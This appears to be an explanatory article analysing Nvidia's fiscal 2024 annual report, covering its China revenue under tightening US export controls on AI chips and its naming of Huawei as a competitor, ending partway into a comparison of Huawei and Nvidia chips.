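# Nvidia's fiscal 2024 annual report: sales to China and Huawei as a named competitor

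## The filing and the export rules behind it

Nvidia, based in Santa Clara, California, is the leading maker of chips for training and running AI systems. On 21 February 2024 it filed its annual report for fiscal 2024, which ended on 28 January. It reported $10.3 billion in revenue from China, including Hong Kong, for the year. It said China's share of its data center revenue fell to a "mid-single digit percentage" in the final quarter, after the US government tightened its export rules. It also named Huawei, a Chinese electronics company that makes its own AI chips, as a competitor.

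The revenue figure carries more weight than the quarterly share and the list of competitors because it is part of the report's audited accounts. The other two are Nvidia's own description of its business.

### What a 10-K contains

A company listed in the United States files its annual report on Form 10-K with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. The form is divided into fixed sections called items. Nvidia reprinted its fiscal 2024 10-K for shareholders in its *Annual Review* (2024). Item 1 describes the business, its products and its competitors. Item 1A covers risk factors, or what could harm the company. In Item 7, management discusses and explains the year's results. The accounts and their notes come at the end.

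PricewaterhouseCoopers, Nvidia's auditor since 2004, concluded that the accounts, the notes and one supporting schedule "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's financial position and results. It also audited Nvidia's internal controls over financial reporting. Such an audit relies on testing samples and gives reasonable assurance, not certainty. The auditors singled out only the provisions for excess inventory and purchase commitments as requiring especially difficult judgment, and not the split of revenue by country.

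The $10.3 billion appears in Note 17 to the accounts, so the auditor's opinion covers it. The opinion does not cover the mid-single-digit share, which appears in Item 7, or the naming of Huawei in Item 1, although the chief executive and the chief financial officer certify the 10-K. Nvidia warned that its statements of belief might rest on "limited or incomplete" information, and identifying competitors is closer to stating a belief than to making an accounting entry.

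### Nvidia's financial year

Nvidia's financial year ends on the last Sunday in January and is named after the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal 2024 ran from 30 January 2023 to 28 January 2024. The new export rule arrived in the last week of October 2023, close to the end of the third quarter on 29 October.

In its results release, Nvidia (2024) reported revenue of $60.9 billion for fiscal 2024, up 126% from the year before, when revenue had barely changed. Most of the growth came from Data Center revenue, Nvidia's term for its sales of AI chips, systems and networking equipment for data centers. This revenue rose 217% to $47.5 billion, and its share of the total grew from 56% to 78%.

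According to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2024 Results*, Data Center revenue rose from $14.5 billion in the third quarter to $18.4 billion in the fourth. The fourth quarter brought in about 39% of the year's Data Center total. When revenue grows this fast, a country's percentage in the filing can shrink even if sales there hold steady.

### The 2022 rules and the chips made to fit them

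The controls come from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that administers export licensing. Its main tool is the license requirement, which means a company needs the government's permission to ship a given product to a given destination.

The restrictions began for Nvidia in the third quarter of fiscal 2023, roughly August to October 2022, when the U.S. government announced license requirements for exports of two of the company's data center chips, the A100 and the newer H100, to China (including Hong Kong and Macau) and Russia. The requirements also covered any system or circuit board containing either chip, including Nvidia's DGX computers.

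On 7 October 2022 the bureau released a general rule on advanced computing chips. It cited national security, on the grounds that such chips can train AI models that help design weapons, support military decisions or run surveillance systems. Nvidia said the license requirement would apply to any future Nvidia chip that met certain thresholds for both peak performance and chip-to-chip input and output. The second threshold measures how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. This speed matters for AI because developers train large models on thousands of chips, which have to share results during training.

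The 2022 rules required a license only for chips that reached both thresholds, so a chip that stayed below either one didn't need a license. Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 as versions of the A100 and H100 that it could sell in China without a license, and they were its main data center products for China for about a year.

The government widened the controls in July 2023, when it told Nvidia that it also needed a license to sell some A100 and H100 products to certain customers and other regions, including some countries in the Middle East. The larger change came in October with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The rule cited additional chips with "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those already controlled, as well as reports of Chinese companies buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data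 centers outside China.

### How the October 2023 rule measures a chip

The new rule dropped the speed of the link between chips as a criterion. According to the National Law Review, a legal publication, the bureau kept the performance threshold from 2022 and added one for "performance density". A chip that exceeded either threshold was now subject to export controls.

The performance measure is called total processing performance. It starts from the multiply-accumulate operation, in which a processor multiplies two numbers and adds a third. AI models consist largely of such steps. The formula is:

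Total processing performance = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the numbers)

The 2 follows an industry convention of counting the multiplication and the addition separately. In practice, one can multiply the speed on a chip's data sheet, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length. The bit length is included because chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers; 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers both score 4,800. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts. Exporters must use the theoretical peak and exclude the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros in the data.

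Performance density is that score divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimeters. The area includes only logic circuits made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind found in advanced chips.

The rule sorts data center chips into two tiers:

- The upper tier takes in any chip that scores 4,800 or more. It also takes in chips that score 1,600 or more with a density of at least 5.92.
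- The lower tier takes in chips that score from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92. It also takes in chips that score 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

A made-up chip shows how the tests interact. Its speed is the bureau's own example of 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, and its silicon is assumed to measure 800 square millimeters. The other rows vary the speed and area, using round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy.

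| Speed at 16 bits (trillion operations per second) | Area (mm²) | Total processing performance | Performance density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 800 | 4,800 | 6.0 | Upper tier, on both tests |
| 150 | 400 | 2,400 | 6.0 | Upper tier, on density |
| 150 | 800 | 2,400 | 3.0 | Lower tier |
| 140 | 800 | 2,240 | 2.8 | Outside both tiers |
| 75 | 200 | 1,200 | 6.0 | Outside both tiers |

The original chip exactly meets the performance threshold (300 × 16 = 4,800) and exceeds the density threshold (4,800 ÷ 800 = 6.0). If the maker cut the design in half, each half would score 2,400, below the performance threshold, but a buyer could install two and get the original computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it added the density test because of this workaround. Halving the chip halves both its score and its area, so its density stays at 6.0 and the smaller chip remains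 in the upper tier.

The last two rows show what the rule still allowed. A maker could sell a chip a quarter of the size, though a buyer would then need four to replace one. Or it could sell a large chip that was deliberately slow for its size. A chip with 800 square millimeters of silicon is controlled at 150 trillion operations per second but not at 140 trillion.

The A800 and H800 fell outside the 2022 rule only because their links were slow, so removing the link test brought them under control without any change to the performance threshold. Nvidia listed both chips among the products exceeding the new limits, along with the A100, H100, L4, L40, L40S and RTX 4090. The RTX 4090 is a gaming card, but the rule covered it because chips not meant for data centers are exempt only if they score below 4,800.

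The bureau would review license applications for upper-tier data center chips bound for China under a presumption of denial. Lower-tier chips could go to China under an exception if the exporter first notified the bureau, which then had 25 days to review the sale. But Nvidia reported in the 10-K that the notification process had not produced approvals for exports to customers in China, and that the company had received no licenses to ship the restricted products there.

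The bureau also extended the license requirement to other destinations, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, and to companies headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there, wherever they operate. The thresholds above are those of October 2023. Officials have since amended the same entry in the control list, as shown in the correction to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

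### The timing, and what Nvidia told investors

The rule generally took effect on 17 November 2023, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia that the license requirements applied immediately to shipments of the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S. The bureau had already defended short notice in answering complaints about the 2022 rule. It argued that a long delay would have given buyers in China time to stockpile.

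The restrictions took effect with six days left in the third quarter, so they affected Nvidia's sales almost entirely in the fourth. The annual figure for China combines about nine months in which Nvidia could freely sell the A800 and H800 there with about three in which it could not, so it is a poor guide to the level of sales at the end of the year.

Nvidia had already warned investors about the new rules when it reported its third-quarter results, according to *Nvidia warns that sales to destinations like China* (King, 2023), published by Bloomberg on 21 November. The company said the rules had not had "a meaningful impact" on the quarter just ended. It expected sales to China and the other affected destinations to "decline significantly" in the fourth quarter, but expected growth elsewhere to more than make up for the loss. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, said the company's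 forecast of about $20 billion in revenue would have been higher without the rules. Nvidia was working on new chips that would not trigger the restrictions, but Kress did not expect them to help much before the quarter ended.

Both parts of the forecast came true. Nvidia's fourth-quarter revenue was $22.1 billion. In the accompanying commentary, Nvidia reported that Data Center sales to China had declined significantly because of the license requirements, while total Data Center revenue rose 27% from the previous quarter. By then the company had begun shipping small volumes of alternative products to China.

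The figure in the November statement, which King reported as about a quarter of Data Center revenue, covered China and the other affected destinations, including countries in the Middle East and elsewhere. The mid-single-digit share in the 10-K is for China alone, so comparing the two would overstate how far China's share fell.

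## What the accounts show about sales to China

Note 17 divides Nvidia's revenue among the United States, Taiwan, China (including Hong Kong) and other countries. The China line covers everything the company sells there, from data center systems to graphics cards for gamers. Nvidia (2024) gave three years of figures:

| Fiscal year | China, including Hong Kong ($ million) | Total revenue ($ million) | China's share |
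|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7,111 | 26,914 | 26% |
| 2023 | 5,785 | 26,974 | 21% |
| 2024 | 10,306 | 60,922 | 17% |

Sales to China rose 78% over fiscal 2024 as a whole, but China's share of revenue fell because sales to the rest of the world rose 139%. US revenue more than tripled, from $8.3 billion to $27.0 billion, mainly because of demand in the segment that includes Nvidia's AI chips.

The drop from fiscal 2022 to fiscal 2023 is harder to interpret. The first license requirements took effect during fiscal 2023, but Nvidia's worldwide gaming revenue also fell 27% that year, and the China figure includes both gaming and data center sales.

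Management reported in Item 7 that China accounted for 19% of Data Center revenue in fiscal 2023 and 14% in fiscal 2024. Total Data Center revenue was $15.0 billion and $47.5 billion in those years, so sales to China were about $2.9 billion and $6.7 billion. Because the percentages are rounded, the second figure could be off by roughly $0.2 billion either way. Even so, Nvidia's data center sales to China more than doubled in fiscal 2024, although tighter restrictions applied during the last three months of the year.

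Subtracting these Data Center estimates from Nvidia's reported revenue from China leaves about $2.9 billion in fiscal 2023 and $3.7 billion in fiscal 2024 for all other products, presumably mostly gaming cards. The subtraction is valid only if Nvidia assigned Data Center revenue to countries the same way as total revenue, which it did not state alongside the percentages.

### The fourth quarter

The annual table has no quarterly figures, but they can be worked out from the company's earlier filings. In Nvidia's *Segment Information* note for the third quarter, sales to China total $8,360 million for the first nine months of fiscal 2024. The fourth quarter is the remainder:

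$10,306 million − $8,360 million = $1,946 million

Sales to China in the third quarter were $4,030 million, so they fell by 52% in a single quarter. The same subtraction works for the other areas:

| Billing location | Third quarter ($ million) | Fourth quarter ($ million) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 6,302 | 12,236 | +94% |
| Taiwan | 4,333 | 4,437 | +2% |
| China, including Hong Kong | 4,030 | 1,946 | −52% |
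| All others, including Singapore | 3,455 | 3,484 | +1% |
| Total | 18,120 | 22,103 | +22% |

China's share of total revenue fell from 22% in the third quarter to 9% in the fourth. The fourth-quarter figures are less reliable than the annual ones because they depend on quarterly reports, which are not audited. But Nvidia gave the same nine-month and third-quarter figures for China a year later, which suggests that it found nothing to correct.

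The third quarter was also an unusually high starting point. Sales to China averaged about $2.2 billion a quarter in the first half of the year. Fourth-quarter sales were only 10% below that level and about twice the $954 million of a year earlier. Some Chinese buyers may have ordered early because they expected tighter rules, but demand was rising fast everywhere, and the accounts don't show how much of the growth came from early orders.

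Data center sales to China fell more steeply than total sales there. If the "mid-single digit" share means 4–6%, China accounted for $0.7–1.1 billion of the $18.4 billion in data center sales that quarter. Other products would then account for $0.8–1.2 billion of sales to China, close to their quarterly average of $0.9 billion over the year, so the company's description is consistent with the accounts.

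If other products also brought in the average of $0.9 billion in the third quarter, data center sales to China were about $3.1 billion that quarter and fell by between two-thirds and three-quarters in the fourth.

Reports differ on China's share of Data Center revenue before the decline. Lim (2024), in *Nvidia's China sales are down to a 'mid-single-digit percentage'*, wrote that China had previously made up "as much as a quarter" of that revenue, but King reported that the figure also included the other restricted destinations.

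The accounts support King's version. In the third quarter, 25% of Data Center revenue would have been $3.6 billion. If all of that had come from China, only $0.4 billion of reported China revenue would be left for all other products, less than half the usual amount. The $3.1 billion estimate is about 21% of Data Center revenue.

The annual percentage leads to a similar estimate. Subtracting the fourth quarter's $0.7–1.1 billion from the year's $6.7 billion leaves $5.6–5.9 billion for the first nine months, or 19–20% of Data Center revenue in that period. China alone therefore fell from about a fifth of Data Center revenue in the first nine months to about a twentieth in the fourth quarter.

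### How much revenue the rule cost Nvidia

If China had kept a 20% share of Data Center revenue in the fourth quarter, it would have accounted for $3.7 billion of the $18.4 billion total, which is $2.6–2.9 billion more than Nvidia actually sold there. But this calculation keeps total revenue fixed, so it in effect assumes that Nvidia sold every chip withheld from China to another customer and lost no revenue overall.

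If Nvidia instead resold none of those chips, its sales to the rest of the world, $17.3–17.7 billion, would have been 80% of a larger total. China's 20% would have been worth $4.3–4.4 billion, and Nvidia's lost sales would have been $3.2–3.7 billion, the upper bound for a 20% share.

The real loss was probably well below that, because Nvidia had more demand than it could easily meet. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in February 2024 that the company had to "allocate [chips] fairly", Lim reported. In the 10-K, Nvidia said that supply was improving and demand was very strong for its Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H800. Nvidia could presumably use much of the H800's manufacturing capacity to make H100s for customers elsewhere. Revenue billed to the United States rose by $5.9 billion in the fourth quarter, nearly three times the $2.1 billion fall in China.

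Still, Nvidia probably lost some sales. Kress's November remark that the rules had lowered the forecast suggests she didn't expect Nvidia to redirect all of its Chinese sales immediately.

### Why the billing location matters

All these country figures are based on where Nvidia bills the customer, and Nvidia warned in Note 17 that the end customer might be somewhere else.

Many customers buy Nvidia's chips through distributors, or through system integrators and manufacturers that build the chips into servers. Nvidia estimated that one such indirect customer accounted for about 19% of its revenue in fiscal 2024. When Nvidia invoices an intermediary, it assigns the revenue to the country of the intermediary's billing address, wherever the servers go.

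The $10.3 billion could therefore be too high or too low as a measure of what Chinese users received. It would be too high if a company in Hong Kong paid for chips and shipped them abroad, and too low if a Chinese company bought through an integrator in Taiwan or had the invoice sent to a foreign subsidiary. The China line also misses smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Readers cannot estimate the net effect from the accounts.

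Nvidia billed customers in Singapore for $2.7 billion in the third quarter of fiscal 2024, five times as much as a year earlier and 15% of its total revenue. The quarterly report listed Singapore separately, but the annual report includes it in the $10.2 billion for "other countries", so readers of the annual report alone can't see how large the Singapore figure had become.

Nvidia later said, in its *Segment Information* note for the quarter ended 27 October 2024, that most shipments associated with Singapore revenue went to other places and that shipments to Singapore "were insignificant". It did not list the destinations.

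According to Fortune (2025), Nvidia said in August 2025 that US-based customers accounted for 99% of the "controlled data center compute revenue" it billed to Singapore in the latest quarter. This makes large hidden sales to Chinese companies through Singapore less likely in that quarter. But the quarter came a year and a half after fiscal 2024 ended, and customers may run their chips outside their home country.

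In the fourth quarter of fiscal 2024, the combined line for Singapore and other countries rose by only $29 million. This suggests that Chinese buyers didn't suddenly shift a large share of their billing to Singapore when the October rule took effect. It doesn't rule out diversion, since Singapore could have grown while other countries shrank, and purchases through American or Taiwanese intermediaries would appear in a different line.

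In November 2026, the US Commerce Department added license requirements for certain advanced chips bound for Singapore and four other countries, according to *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times.

### Recovery in fiscal 2025

Nvidia still used billing location in its quarterly reports for fiscal 2025, and Fortune's figures for the quarter to July 2025 follow the same basis. They can therefore extend the series, although the table leaves out the two quarters between October 2024 and July 2025:

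| Quarter ended | Revenue billed to China, including Hong Kong ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | 4.0 |
| January 2024 | 1.9 |
| April 2024 | 2.5 |
| July 2024 | 3.7 |
| October 2024 | 5.4 |
| July 2025 | 2.8 |

The figure for the April 2024 quarter is again what remains after subtracting the following two quarters from the nine-month total of $11.6 billion. That total already exceeded Nvidia's revenue from China for all of fiscal 2024.

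Within a year of the October 2023 rule, Nvidia's quarterly sales to China were a third higher than in the last quarter before the rule took full effect, but their share of its revenue had recovered only to 15%, compared with 22% before. The low fourth-quarter figure in the 10-K was therefore a poor predictor of Nvidia's sales in China over the following year, though a better indication of China's reduced share of revenue.

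Much of the recovery probably came from the H20, a Hopper chip that Nvidia designed for China with its processing power reduced to meet the new limits. The revenue figure for China combines the H20 with gaming cards and other products, so it does not show how much the chip contributed.

### Licenses for the H20 and H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration also required a license for exports of the H20 to mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026), an article on Nvidia's results in the Chinese business press, described the requirement as a bargaining chip in the US-China tariff dispute. Nvidia's chips disappeared from the Chinese market for a time, and the company took a charge against its earnings for H20 inventory and orders it no longer needed.

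In the quarter to July 2025, Nvidia's revenue billed to China was $2.8 billion, down from $3.7 billion a year earlier. The $2.8 billion was about 6% of Nvidia's total revenue and included products other than AI chips.

The government then began to allow H20 sales under license, but orders did not recover. Kress said in August 2025 that H20 sales could reach $5 billion in the next quarter if geopolitical issues eased, Fortune reported. Nvidia left those sales out of its forecast. They came to about $50 million, according to a summary of the November earnings call by VectorShift, a software company. The summary attributed the missing orders to geopolitical issues and stronger competition in China.

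Those sales were less than 0.1% of the quarter's $57 billion in revenue, the total Kress gave in Nvidia's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). US permission was not enough to bring the business back. The explanation on the call does not show how much of the shortfall came from politics and how much from Chinese customers preferring other chips.

Without those orders, Nvidia's Data Center revenue still grew to $194 billion in fiscal 2026, about four times the fiscal 2024 figure (Nvidia, 2026).

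The next chip Nvidia was permitted to sell to China was the H200, which was far more capable than the H20. Nvidia had unveiled it in late 2023 as the successor to the H100, according to Fortune (2023). In mid-July 2026, Caixin reported, senior Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler said that deliveries to China had begun, but in very limited numbers.

In the quarter ended 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper data center products to China. Kress, by then also interim chief executive, said when presenting the results in November that Nvidia would ship no more of these products to China and that its forecast included no revenue from them.

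Nvidia reported total Data Center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter, so the $2.4 billion from the licensed chips was about 2% of the total. The dollar amount was more than twice the $0.7–1.1 billion estimated for all data center sales to China in the last quarter of fiscal 2024, but the share was less than half as large. The $2.4 billion covers only the licensed chips, not all revenue billed to China, so it does not belong in the series above.

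In its outlook for that same quarter, Nvidia had assumed no data center compute revenue from China, but it went on to sell $2.4 billion of Hopper products there. Nvidia was leaving uncertain sales out of the forecast, not predicting that there would be none. It made the same assumption in November 2026, when Kress also said that the Hopper shipments had ended. Even if the assumption proves correct this time, Nvidia could still record revenue from China, because "data center compute" excludes its gaming cards and networking equipment.

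## What Nvidia said about Huawei and competition

Nvidia discussed its rivals in two parts of its fiscal 2024 10-K, both outside the accounts. In Item 1 it listed its competitors, including Huawei. In Item 1A it argued that export controls were helping foreign chipmakers, but it didn't mention Huawei in that argument.

### The five categories of competitor

Nvidia sorted its competitors into five categories:

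- **Accelerators:** graphics processing units (GPUs) and other chips that do most of the computing in AI. This is Nvidia's main business.
- **Cloud companies:** those that design AI hardware for their own services.
- **Arm-based CPUs:** general-purpose processors built on technology from the British company Arm.
- **Systems-on-chip:** chips that combine a processor with other functions, used in servers, cars, robots and gaming devices.
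- **Networking:** the switches, adapters and cables that connect the machines in a data center.

A year earlier, in its fiscal 2023 10-K, Nvidia used the same five categories but didn't name Huawei in any of them.

| Category | Companies named in fiscal 2024 | Change from fiscal 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | AMD, Huawei, Intel | Added Huawei |
| Cloud companies | Alibaba, Alphabet, Amazon, Baidu, Huawei, Microsoft | Added Huawei and Microsoft |
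| Arm-based CPUs | Amazon, Huawei, Microsoft | Added all three; previously no names |
| Systems-on-chip | Ambarella, AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Qualcomm, Renesas, Samsung, Tesla | None |
| Networking | AMD, Arista, Broadcom, Cisco, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Huawei, Intel, Lumentum, Marvell | Added Huawei; dropped Applied Optoelectronics and Juniper |

Huawei appears in four categories, more than any other company, while AMD and Intel appear in three each. The count reflects how much of Nvidia's product range Huawei overlaps with, but it doesn't measure how much business Huawei takes. Nvidia described itself as a supplier of nearly everything in an AI data center, from processors to networking and software, and Huawei sells a similar range.

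Nvidia listed Alibaba and Baidu, the other Chinese companies it named, only as cloud companies. It used that category for businesses whose own teams design hardware for their "internal solutions or platforms". A cloud company that makes its own AI chips may buy fewer from Nvidia, but it doesn't necessarily sell its chips to other companies. Nvidia also listed Huawei as a supplier of accelerators, so Huawei's chips could replace Nvidia's at other Chinese companies.

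The day after the filing, Reuters published *Nvidia identifies Huawei as top competitor for the first time in filing* (Cherney and Nellis, 2024). The article cites an earlier Reuters report that Baidu had ordered Huawei chips in 2023 because it expected tighter US rules.

Nvidia introduced the names in each category with "such as", so they are examples, and a company's absence is weak evidence that Nvidia didn't consider it a competitor. Huawei sells computers for automated driving to Chinese carmakers, but Nvidia didn't list it under systems-on-chip. Nvidia also didn't name Cambricon, a Chinese company that specializes in AI chips.

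### Whether Huawei's inclusion was new

Huawei was also missing from the list of competitors in Nvidia's *Form 10-K* for fiscal 2021. Cherney and Nellis reported that the fiscal 2024 filing was the first to list Huawei as a competitor, as did Radio Free Asia's *Did NVIDIA describe Huawei as its ‘biggest competitor’?*, a March 2024 fact-check that found Baidu in the 2023 report and Alibaba as early as 2022. Neither article gives the number of years of filings its writers checked. The claim is therefore well supported for the years just before 2024, when AI chips became Nvidia's main business, but less certain for earlier years.

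Nvidia's expansion into CPUs explains part of the change. In early 2023 it had not yet shipped Grace, its Arm-based data center CPU, and expected to send out samples in the first half of fiscal 2024. Its filing that year listed Arm-based CPUs as a source of competition without naming any companies. By the next filing, Nvidia was offering its own CPUs, and it named Amazon, Huawei and Microsoft together as competitors.

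That explanation doesn't work for the other three categories. Accelerators were already Nvidia's core business, and it had expanded its networking business by acquiring Mellanox in fiscal 2021. Huawei was also already in these markets, having sold networking equipment for decades and launched its Ascend 910 AI chip in 2019.

Nvidia also added Microsoft to the list that year and dropped two networking companies. Microsoft had announced its first in-house AI accelerator and Arm-based CPU in November 2023, which probably explains its inclusion. The reason for adding Huawei is less obvious. Huawei may have become a more serious rival during the year, especially once the October 2023 rule blocked Nvidia's main data center products for China, or Nvidia may have been correcting an old omission. Nvidia declined to comment when Reuters asked about the filing.

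### How much choice Nvidia had

Item 101(c) of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rulebook for the parts of a filing outside the accounts, specifies what companies must include when they describe their business. Since November 2020 it has contained a list of suggested topics, including "competitive conditions", according to National Law Review. A company must cover a topic only if it is material, meaning roughly that a reasonable investor would consider it important.

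In *Modernization of Regulation S-K Items 101, 103, and 105* (2020), the SEC said this approach should give companies flexibility to decide what to disclose about competition. It refused a request to state explicitly that companies need not reveal sensitive information, because it thought the flexibility was enough protection.

The SEC's current item has no instruction about naming competitors. Before the item changed in November 2020, companies generally didn't have to name them unless they knew that one or a few dominated the industry.

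Nvidia therefore had considerable discretion over which competitors to name, and a year earlier it had named none for Arm-based CPUs. But a company that names minor rivals and leaves out an important one risks misleading investors, so it is reasonable to infer that Nvidia considered Huawei important enough to mention. The SEC didn't require Nvidia to say how important, and Nvidia didn't give market shares or rank its competitors by size.

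### From "a top competitor" to "biggest competitor"

Nvidia introduced its list of competitors with the words "Our current competitors include". Cherney and Nellis of Reuters wrote that the company had identified Huawei as "a top competitor in several categories". Nvidia did list Huawei in several categories, but it did not call it a "top" competitor.

News reports soon used stronger wording. On 23 February the Chinese-language service of Deutsche Welle, the German public broadcaster, reported that Nvidia had listed Huawei as its biggest competitor, according to Radio Free Asia. Reference News, a Chinese state-run newspaper, repeated the claim the next day, citing Deutsche Welle. The state-run Global Times also carried it, and Lianhe Zaobao in Singapore and United Daily News in Taiwan published similar reports.

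Chinese state media therefore helped spread the error but didn't start it. Radio Free Asia's fact-checking team, Asia Fact Check Lab, didn't establish how Deutsche Welle arrived at the phrase. It may be a loose translation, because "top competitor" can mean either one of the leading rivals or the foremost one.

Asia Fact Check Lab rated the claim misleading. It pointed out that Nvidia had not called Huawei its "biggest" or a "major" competitor and had listed it alongside many other companies. The Lab is part of Radio Free Asia, which the US government funds, but anyone can check this finding against the 10-K. The filing lists the names in every category alphabetically, which is why Huawei comes before Intel among the accelerator suppliers.

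### The argument in the risk factors

Only smaller companies may omit risk factors from a 10-K, according to the SEC's small-entity guide to *Modernization of Regulation S-K Items 101, 103, and 105*. Nvidia argued in its section on export controls that the rules were shifting business to its competitors in several ways.

Export license applications take time, and Nvidia complained that the government decides them in a closed process without clear standards. A license may also come with conditions that the customer can't accept. Nvidia also has more trouble promising technical support before and after a sale. A Chinese customer planning a data center may therefore prefer a supplier that can guarantee delivery. Nvidia said such customers might turn to chipmakers in China, Europe and Israel.

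Nvidia argued that US export controls could also hurt its sales outside China. A company that sells servers worldwide would rather have one design that it can ship anywhere. If the US keeps changing which chips and destinations are restricted, the company can avoid the restrictions by using other chips, which Nvidia called "design-out". Nvidia said foreign governments may also urge companies to buy from its rivals.

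Developing an advanced chip takes years, and the US government may restrict exports of an American chip before it is ready for sale. Nvidia also said this made US chips a riskier investment and could lead investors to put more money into foreign competitors, whose products are less likely to be covered by US controls.

Nvidia presented some of these effects as facts and others as possibilities:

| Who is affected | What Nvidia said had happened | What Nvidia said might happen |
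|---|---|---|
| Nvidia itself | Controls had harmed its competitive position and put it at a disadvantage to some rivals | Further harm if the rules changed again; exclusion from all or part of the Chinese market |
| Customers in China | No claim that they had switched because of licensing | They might turn to suppliers in China, Europe and Israel |
| Customers in less restricted countries | Controls had encouraged them to design out some US chips | More might do so |
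| Foreign governments | Controls had encouraged them to ask Nvidia's customers to buy from rivals | More such requests |
| Investors | No claim | They might put more money into foreign competitors |

The possible effects Nvidia listed include Chinese customers switching to local chips, which is the effect most relevant to Huawei. Nvidia's wording was cautious, given the reported Baidu order and the fall in its data center sales to China. But the fall in sales doesn't by itself show that customers switched. They could also have used stockpiled chips, rented computing power abroad or bought less.

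Nvidia was more definite about customers and governments outside China, but it didn't identify any of them or estimate the sales it had lost, so outsiders can't check those statements or tell whether they describe a few cases or a broad trend.

### A legal warning and a policy argument

Part of this language is ordinary legal caution. Shareholders can sue a company for hiding a risk, but they have little reason to sue over a warning that proves unnecessary. Nvidia disclosed in the same 10-K that it was defending such a suit, a class action by shareholders who accused it of misleading them about how cryptocurrency mining affected demand for its chips in 2017 and 2018.

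Securities law also helps explain why Nvidia so often wrote that something had happened and might happen again. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders proceed with a suit against Alphabet over risk disclosures that treated a problem as hypothetical after it had allegedly occurred. If Nvidia knew that customers were designing its chips out of their products, describing this only as a future risk would have risked a similar suit.

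Nvidia also had a commercial interest in looser rules, and parts of the text read like a case for them. Nvidia repeatedly blamed "excessive or shifting" export controls. Investors need to know that the rules are changing and what this may cost, but calling them excessive is a policy judgment. Nvidia's argument that controls strengthen foreign chipmakers is also one a company would make when asking officials for fewer restrictions.

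Nvidia probably had both motives. Its statements about past harm deserve more weight than its forecasts because it could face legal consequences if it knew they were false. But even if all the statements are true, they show only that the controls hurt Nvidia. The US government imposed the controls to limit China's access to advanced computing, and they could do that even if Nvidia lost customers. Whether they do depends largely on how many good chips Huawei and other Chinese companies can make.

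### Jensen Huang's remarks

Huang publicly called Huawei a rival two months before the 10-K named it as a competitor. Speaking to reporters in Singapore in December 2023, he listed it among Nvidia's strong competitors, along with Intel and a growing number of startups.

Huang went further in April 2025, when he told a technology conference in Washington that Huawei was one of the most formidable technology companies in the world. In Taipei the following month, he called the export controls a failure. He said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50% in about four years, and that the restrictions had spurred Chinese companies to develop faster.

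Huang's argument was close to the one in the risk factors, but without the qualifications. Nvidia had said in the 10-K that licensing might push Chinese customers toward alternatives, while Huang said that the controls had strengthened Chinese companies. The H20 license requirement was only weeks old, so he had an immediate reason to stress Huawei's strength. His comments are good evidence of Nvidia's public position, but weaker evidence of what Huawei could do.

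### The fiscal 2025 and 2026 filings

In its 10-Ks for fiscal 2025 and 2026, Nvidia named Huawei in the same four categories, alongside the same companies, and didn't expand on its place in the list. The fiscal 2026 list had only trivial changes in wording, and the names under accelerators were still AMD, Huawei and Intel.

Nvidia's description of the Chinese market changed much more. In the business section of its fiscal 2023 report, it described the effect of the first license requirements as "difficult to quantify." In fiscal 2024, it said export controls had harmed its competitive position and further changes to the rules might harm it more, a warning it repeated in fiscal 2025. In fiscal 2026, Nvidia said its position would suffer further harm over the long term if the restrictions merely stayed in place.

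Nvidia also said it was "effectively foreclosed" from the Chinese market for data center computing at the end of fiscal 2026. It said this had "helped our competitors build larger developer and customer ecosystems" to challenge it worldwide. An ecosystem here means the programmers, software and customers around a type of chip. Developers who have written software for one company's chips have to spend time and money adapting it to another's, so the customers a rival gains in China could help it elsewhere too.

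In fiscal 2024 Nvidia said only that licensing "may benefit" certain competitors. Two years later it reported the benefit as a fact, though it again didn't name Huawei in that passage or give any figures. It also no longer attributed its exclusion to the US government alone, saying it couldn't offer a competitive data center product that both the US and Chinese governments would approve.

Nvidia's list of competitors stayed almost the same while the company went from reporting reduced sales in China to describing itself as shut out, so the list was a poor guide to how competition there was developing.

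## What outside evidence shows about Huawei and China's chip supply

Nvidia's filing shows that its data center sales to China fell sharply in the last quarter of fiscal 2024, but it doesn't show whether Huawei gained the lost business. That depends on how well Huawei's chips worked, how many it could make, and what alternatives Chinese companies had.

### The Ascend 910B in early 2024

When Nvidia filed the report, Huawei's main AI chip was the Ascend 910B. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes Nvidia's chips, had made the earlier Ascend 910 until US export controls cut Huawei off in 2020. Huawei then turned to SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, estimated that Huawei needed at least two years to redesign the chip and start making it in China.

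| Chip | Peak speed at 16 bits (trillion operations per second) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910B, fastest version | 400 | 64 | 1,600 |
| Nvidia A100, 80 GB version | 312 | 80 | about 2,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 96 | about 4,000 |

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory.

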